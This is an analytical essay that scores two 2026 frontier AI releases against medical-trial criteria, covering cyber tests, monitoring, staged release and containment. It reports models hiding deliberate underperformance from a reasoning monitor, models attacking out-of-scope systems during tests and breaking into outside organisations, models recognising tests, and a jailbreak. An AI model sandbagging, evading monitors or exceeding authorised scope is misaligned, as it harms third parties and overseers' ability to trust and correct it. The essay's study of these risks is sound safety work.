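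A developer can still measure a jump it did not predict if it tests the finished model before release. OpenAI describes Astra as "a significant jump in cyber capabilities", a judgement it could make only by testing the model. Testing only the first release would not be enough, because a later version with the same name may be more capable. After AISI had tested one version of Mythos Preview, a newer version with the same name completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

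## The criteria applied to frontier AI releases

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had made widely available, while Opus 5.5 mainly made existing abilities cheaper. Newer models have since overtaken both, including Claude Mythos 5.2, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The September releases are still a good test of the medical criteria, because a committee applying them well should be able to distinguish a large gain in ability from a lower price.

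### Product updates or experiments on the public

The best-known case for treating AI releases as ordinary is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades. Companies and institutions need time to reorganise around a new tool, and they are slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so people usually have a chance to find problems before everyone depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by changing the model alone, because nobody can tell from the text of a persuasive email whether it is marketing or fraud. They would put most defences where the harm happens, for example in email filters.

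In an earlier paper, from 2024, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others proposed a way to judge a single release of an open model, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. They would judge the model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that from search engines and other existing tools. An assessor describes a specific threat, works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences work against it, and then looks for evidence that the model makes it worse.

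Together these arguments make a strong case for leaving most releases alone. If a new model can do only what last month's model could, blocking it protects hardly anyone and deprives people, including those who defend computer networks, of a cheaper tool.

The problem is that the baseline changes with each release. Once one company has released a model that can write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), its rivals can say that their own models add little to what is already available. Each small increase then becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison, as happened with surgical meshes.

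Critics have also questioned the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That doesn't mean governments should slow releases, and the reply argues against holding back defensive abilities while adversaries build offensive ones. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws about harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

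On the opposing view, a release is an experiment on the public. This view rests on Ibo van de Poel's account, in which a technology is experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks. When Astra came out, nobody had used it on a large scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests, describes the results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities that the testers missed. OpenAI also keeps testing after release and adjusts its safeguards based on what it finds. Similarly, a doctor would be experimenting if she gave a new drug to millions of people and changed the dose based on their reactions.

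The Future of Life Institute brought the language of experiments into public debate about AI with its March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and for safety rules that independent experts would audit. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar demand without using the word "experiment". It proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally.

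The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research on AI's risks and monitor how people use AI. They disagree mainly about what should happen while the evidence is missing. Treating releases as product updates means a critic has to show that a model adds risk before anyone delays it, while treating them as experiments means the developer has to show that it has limited the risk before anyone is exposed.

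### Scoring GPT-6 Astra

**Risk profile.** Astra's risk profile changed most in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach Critical, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

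OpenAI's experts tested this by giving Astra a browser and an operating system to break into. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

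The security company Irregular got a less dramatic result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hacking challenges, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results may differ because OpenAI's experts let Astra run for a very long time with up to 64 helper agents. In both tests, Astra was a large improvement over Sol.

The change in biology was small. Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529 on a test of predicting how well virus shells package their contents. OpenAI kept Astra at the High level for biology and below High for the ability to improve AI itself.

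**Mechanism.** OpenAI trained Astra in the same general way as its earlier reasoning models, so the mechanism looks familiar, but people can now see less of it. Reasoning models write out their working in a "chain of thought", which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. AISI estimated that, without writing anything out, Astra can solve competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol can solve ones that take people about four minutes. OpenAI also instructed both models to do badly on a test and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

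Monitoring results from earlier models are therefore a weaker guide to Astra, much as injury rates from open surgery were a poor guide to keyhole surgery. OpenAI thinks the danger is limited for now because it found no sign that Astra can hide the long reasoning harder tasks require.

**Precedent.** OpenAI compares Astra with Sol throughout, but Sol is a poor standard for good behaviour. In one test, OpenAI set extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a shortcut in a system that the models had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at the highest effort, and Astra in none. This is a real improvement, but a model can be much safer than Sol and still be unsafe, just as a hip implant can be better than a recalled one without being safe.

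AISI's results are harder to reconcile with the claim that Astra stays within its limits. In simulated security tests, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The Next Web reported in September that AISI later found completed attacks of this kind in 29.2% of Astra's runs and 6.3% of Sol's. Part of the gap may be due to skill, since a more capable model completes more of the attacks it starts, but that doesn't reduce the risk to possible victims.

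**Exposure.** OpenAI's products have about 1.2 billion weekly users, though not all of them can use Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* promised the most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers, and then to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit under the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The number of users therefore greatly overstates how many people can easily get the dangerous ability, but the standard safeguards have to hold for everyone else.

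The number of ordinary mistakes also depends on how much people use a model. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object to what the model did. At these rates, the total number of serious actions will rise if people give Astra more than about 2.1 times as many tasks as they gave Sol.

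Neither model had a flag in the worst category, actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. But 54,218 tasks is a small sample for a product of this size. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000. If 1% of OpenAI's users gave Astra one similar task a week, that rate would produce about 660 cases a week. The real figure may be zero, and users' tasks will differ from those of OpenAI's staff.

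**Validation.** OpenAI tested Astra more widely than most hospitals test a new operation. Several outside groups took part, but they had little time. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days and could read the model's reasoning for only two. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction.

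### Scoring Claude Opus 5.5

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model matches Claude Fable 5.1 "on most work" and is 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5. Fable is the generally available version of Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful line.

**Risk profile and precedent.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests. Anthropic treats both models as able to help with known weapons but not with new ones. Opus 5.5 does at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported in the card.

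How close the precedent is depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Opus 5.5 is therefore not a large step beyond Mythos 5.1, but it is a large one beyond Opus 5, the two-month-old model it replaces. Anthropic reports both comparisons. Someone assessing marginal risk would compare Opus 5.5 with the more capable earlier model, because people could already use Fable 5.1. Someone worried about a business that switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would compare those two.

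Each release can also become a precedent for later ones. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 found that the model did not advance the capability frontier. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated "very low". Alignment risk is the risk that a model does harm by acting against its developers' intentions. Within weeks of Opus 5's release, after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its rating for this risk to "low", which made the comparison less reassuring. Anthropic seems to have kept assessing models by comparison, since Mowshowitz's review of Mythos 5.2 describes the model's alignment assessment as a "delta", a change from the last one.

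Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as an upgrade to Opus 5, with gains in coding, computer use, science and long professional tasks. None of these gains suggests that the model works by a new mechanism.

**Exposure.** A lower price lets more people use a model and use it more often. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts that a model about as capable as Mythos should get the same rating, provided somebody has confirmed that half the price and greater speed don't change the answer. Both can change it. If a hacking attempt succeeds 5% of the time and a criminal can afford 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64%. If each attempt costs 40% less, the same money buys 33 attempts and the chance rises to 82%, even though the model is no better at hacking.

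**Validation.** Frontier Design and METR tested Opus 5.5 before release. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026) describes both as independent AI safety research groups. The model also got the best score so far on Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. But when Anthropic tested it as a coding agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Its safety in public use therefore depends heavily on those safeguards, which Anthropic considers about as robust as the ones on Fable 5.1.

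### Where the criteria disagree

| Criterion | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or unknown risk | Yes in cyber, little change in biology | Little change from Mythos 5.1, large change in cyber from Opus 5 |
| New mechanism | Partly: more of the reasoning is unwritten | No sign of one |
| Distance from a validated precedent | Far in cyber, and the precedent behaved badly | Close to Fable 5.1, which was three weeks old |
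| Number of people exposed | Very large, with the riskiest abilities restricted | Likely to grow because of the price |
| Properly tested | Widely, but briefly by outsiders | Partly, with heavy reliance on earlier models |

A committee would easily conclude that Astra needs formal study, because its cyber abilities clearly meet the risk criterion and nothing else in the table is a good reason to exempt it. Its biology results alone would not have justified a new study. Each capability therefore needs its own verdict, much as a treatment validated for one disease may be untested for another.

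Opus 5.5 is harder to judge because a reviewer would let it through on precedent alone but stop it on exposure alone. Exposure matters most when a question is still open, and the main open question for Opus 5.5 is what happens when many more people can afford its abilities. Anthropic and others had measured those abilities on very similar models, but nobody had measured the effects of wider access. More laboratory tests wouldn't reveal those effects, but monitoring actual use might, if Anthropic decided beforehand what to look for and compared the results with those for Fable 5.1.

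A three-week-old precedent also leaves little time for problems to appear, compared with about two years for the typical predicate of an AI medical device.

### How far the medical comparison holds

A doctor tries a new treatment on a particular patient, who stands to gain from it and bears most of the risk. With AI, the gains and the risks can fall on different people. One user may get working code from Astra while another uses Astra to attack a hospital's network. The hospital's patients would suffer even if they had never used an AI model, and no consent form could cover them. Antibiotic resistance is the closest medical parallel. The Belmont Report gives little help here because it left social experimentation to a later body.

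Doctors also have a standard of care to compare a new treatment with, even if they argue about it. An AI release could be compared with the developer's last model, a rival's model, a search engine or no AI at all. The choice can change the answer, as the cyber results for Opus 5.5 show.

The evidence for a drug or device concerns its stated purpose, but frontier models are not limited to a stated purpose. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An FDA reviewer might well have asked whether dots were a new intended use. Customers also invent many uses without telling anyone.

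Statistics from medicine also apply poorly when someone is trying to cause the failure. The rule of three assumes that the next 1,000 cases will resemble the last 1,000, but an attacker looks for the one request that gets past the safeguards, then repeats it and tells others. OpenAI hired four private companies to break Astra's safeguards, and they found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. This is good evidence of how hard the safeguards are to break, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

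Withdrawal is easier for some AI models than for almost any medical product. Astra and Opus 5.5 run on computers that their developers control or can cut off, so the developers can withdraw them in hours, while a hip implant stays in the patient. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government made Anthropic take Fable 5 offline three days after its release because of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. But nobody can recall an open model's weights once people have copied them. A developer who publishes weights goes straight to the last stage of exposure, so any formal study has to happen before publication. Withdrawing a hosted model also doesn't undo a theft or delete an exploit that somebody has saved.

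### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Most safety tests measure what a model can do, but a formal study can measure what people can do with it. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory biology. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with access to mid-2025 AI models or a group with only the internet. Both groups attempted practical tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus from its genetic material. The investigators registered their main outcome in advance and didn't know who was in which group.

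The main outcome was completing the whole sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without the models, but that gap could plausibly be chance. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after the trial, they could have reported it as evidence of danger by choosing cell culture, or of safety by choosing completion.

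Because so few people finished, the trial's results are imprecise. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with anything from a nine-percentage-point fall in the completion rate to a six-point rise, which would nearly double it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

The trial is still valuable, because it checks whether test scores predict how much a model actually helps people. OpenAI rates Astra as High in biology based largely on written tests. On one set of virology questions, Astra scored 55.8%, while the experts averaged 22.1%. A high written score may not translate into real help, just as opening an artery with a stent looked like success but didn't prevent heart attacks. OpenAI calls the rating a precaution and says that laboratory studies of how much models help people could change it.

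Supporters of both positions on AI releases should welcome such trials. The control group has existing tools, so the difference between the groups is a direct estimate of marginal risk. The participants, unlike the public, have also consented.

The main objection is that such trials are too slow. The participants worked in the summer of 2025, the results appeared the following February, and by September OpenAI had released Astra. No comparable trial has tested the models of 2026. A developer who waited for one before each release would release very little. But investigators could keep the same tasks and control group, and add a new group whenever a much more capable model appears. They could start testing the finished model before its release, and reserve such trials for the few abilities where a mistake would be worst.

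### Outcomes, stages and stopping rules

Current tests fall short of formal study mainly in how developers use the results. On OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge, which has an expert baseline of 80%, Astra scored 63% by its answers alone. It refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. Counting refusals as correct is the more cautious method, and OpenAI used it for earlier models too. A rule fixed before the test would prevent a less careful company from choosing whichever method gave the result it wanted.

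OpenAI describes its thresholds for the most dangerous biological abilities as preliminary, and it is retiring two older tests. In one of them, the name of a setting revealed how many correct answers there were, a flaw that some earlier versions of the model detected and a reviewer might have caught. It is easier to hold Anthropic to its threshold for AI research, because part of that threshold is whether AI has doubled the pace of development. But Mowshowitz complains that the autonomy tests were so easy for Opus 5 that Anthropic had to rely on impressions instead.

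Staged exposure would need little delay to catch common problems. At the rate in OpenAI's rerun of coding tasks, 16,000 new tasks should produce about ten serious flags. If outside users got twice as many, the company would usually notice after 16,000 tasks, which a popular product can reach quickly. Rare or slow harms take longer to detect. Somebody may use a model to find a flaw in August and exploit it in December, and no number of tasks on the first day would reveal that. So the length of each stage should depend on how long the harm takes to show, as well as on the number of users.

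OpenAI released Astra in stages but hasn't said what result would have stopped it from moving to the next stage. Its monitors can pause or end a single conversation that looks dangerous, sometimes after the harm is done. A trial's stopping rule applies to every participant. A similar rule for a model might require the developer to withdraw access to a certain ability after a stated number of confirmed attacks. The Fable 5 episode shows why both sides might want such a rule. Mowshowitz objects that everyone already knew experts could get past a model's safeguards, and that this hadn't been a reason for withdrawal before.

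Developers do stop some releases. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Stopping rules are meant to produce this kind of decision, and OpenAI deserves credit for making it. But outsiders can't tell how many failures led to the decision, or whether OpenAI would have released a model with slightly fewer. Without a published limit, they also can't check whether its successor, GPT-6.2, was held to the same standard or a lower one.

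### Who reviews the study

An ethics board can refuse a medical study, whereas the outside groups that tested Astra could only report what they found. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were good enough.

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would give outsiders more time and access. Anthropic has committed to it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company could watch a model during training and internal use, before any customer or regulator has seen it. They would more often have three months to study a model instead of three days. They would still have less power than an ethics board unless they could delay a release. People who work beside a development team for months may also come to share its hopes.

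A safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, could make their job more precise. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and in 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described how AI developers might do the same. A developer could argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try.

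OpenAI can argue that Astra is not capable enough to be dangerous in biology, because the model fell short of the Critical thresholds. It can't argue this for cybersecurity, so there it has to rely on controls and the model's good behaviour, and its own findings weaken both arguments. The controls include monitors that read the model's reasoning, which has become less revealing. The evidence of good behaviour comes partly from tests that the model may have recognised as tests. With a safety case, a reviewer could ask, before the results came in, what result would make OpenAI abandon each argument.

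### When the test does the harm

Some of the 2026 tests harmed people who had nothing to do with them. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike the volunteers in the TGN1412 trial, these organisations hadn't agreed to take part. An ethics board that considered only the people enrolled in a study would have overlooked the risk to them, because the tests enrolled nobody.

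A study of dangerous abilities therefore needs containment as well as a protocol. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test systems, encrypted saved copies of Astra, extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use, and kept staff on call to stop it. Managers paused any work that didn't meet the new rules. Biologists who handle dangerous microbes must meet similar requirements before an experiment starts.

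Strict containment makes some tests less informative. AISI used other AI models to simulate the network in its tests, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. But Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation, so AISI can't yet say whether Astra would have attacked a target it believed was real. A model that calls its target fake may also be wrong. In earlier incidents, models from other companies said this about real systems and then acted outside their limits. OpenAI's browser test instead gave Astra web access while experts watched throughout. This gave better evidence of what Astra can do against real software, but safety depended on people noticing in time if the model went somewhere it shouldn't.
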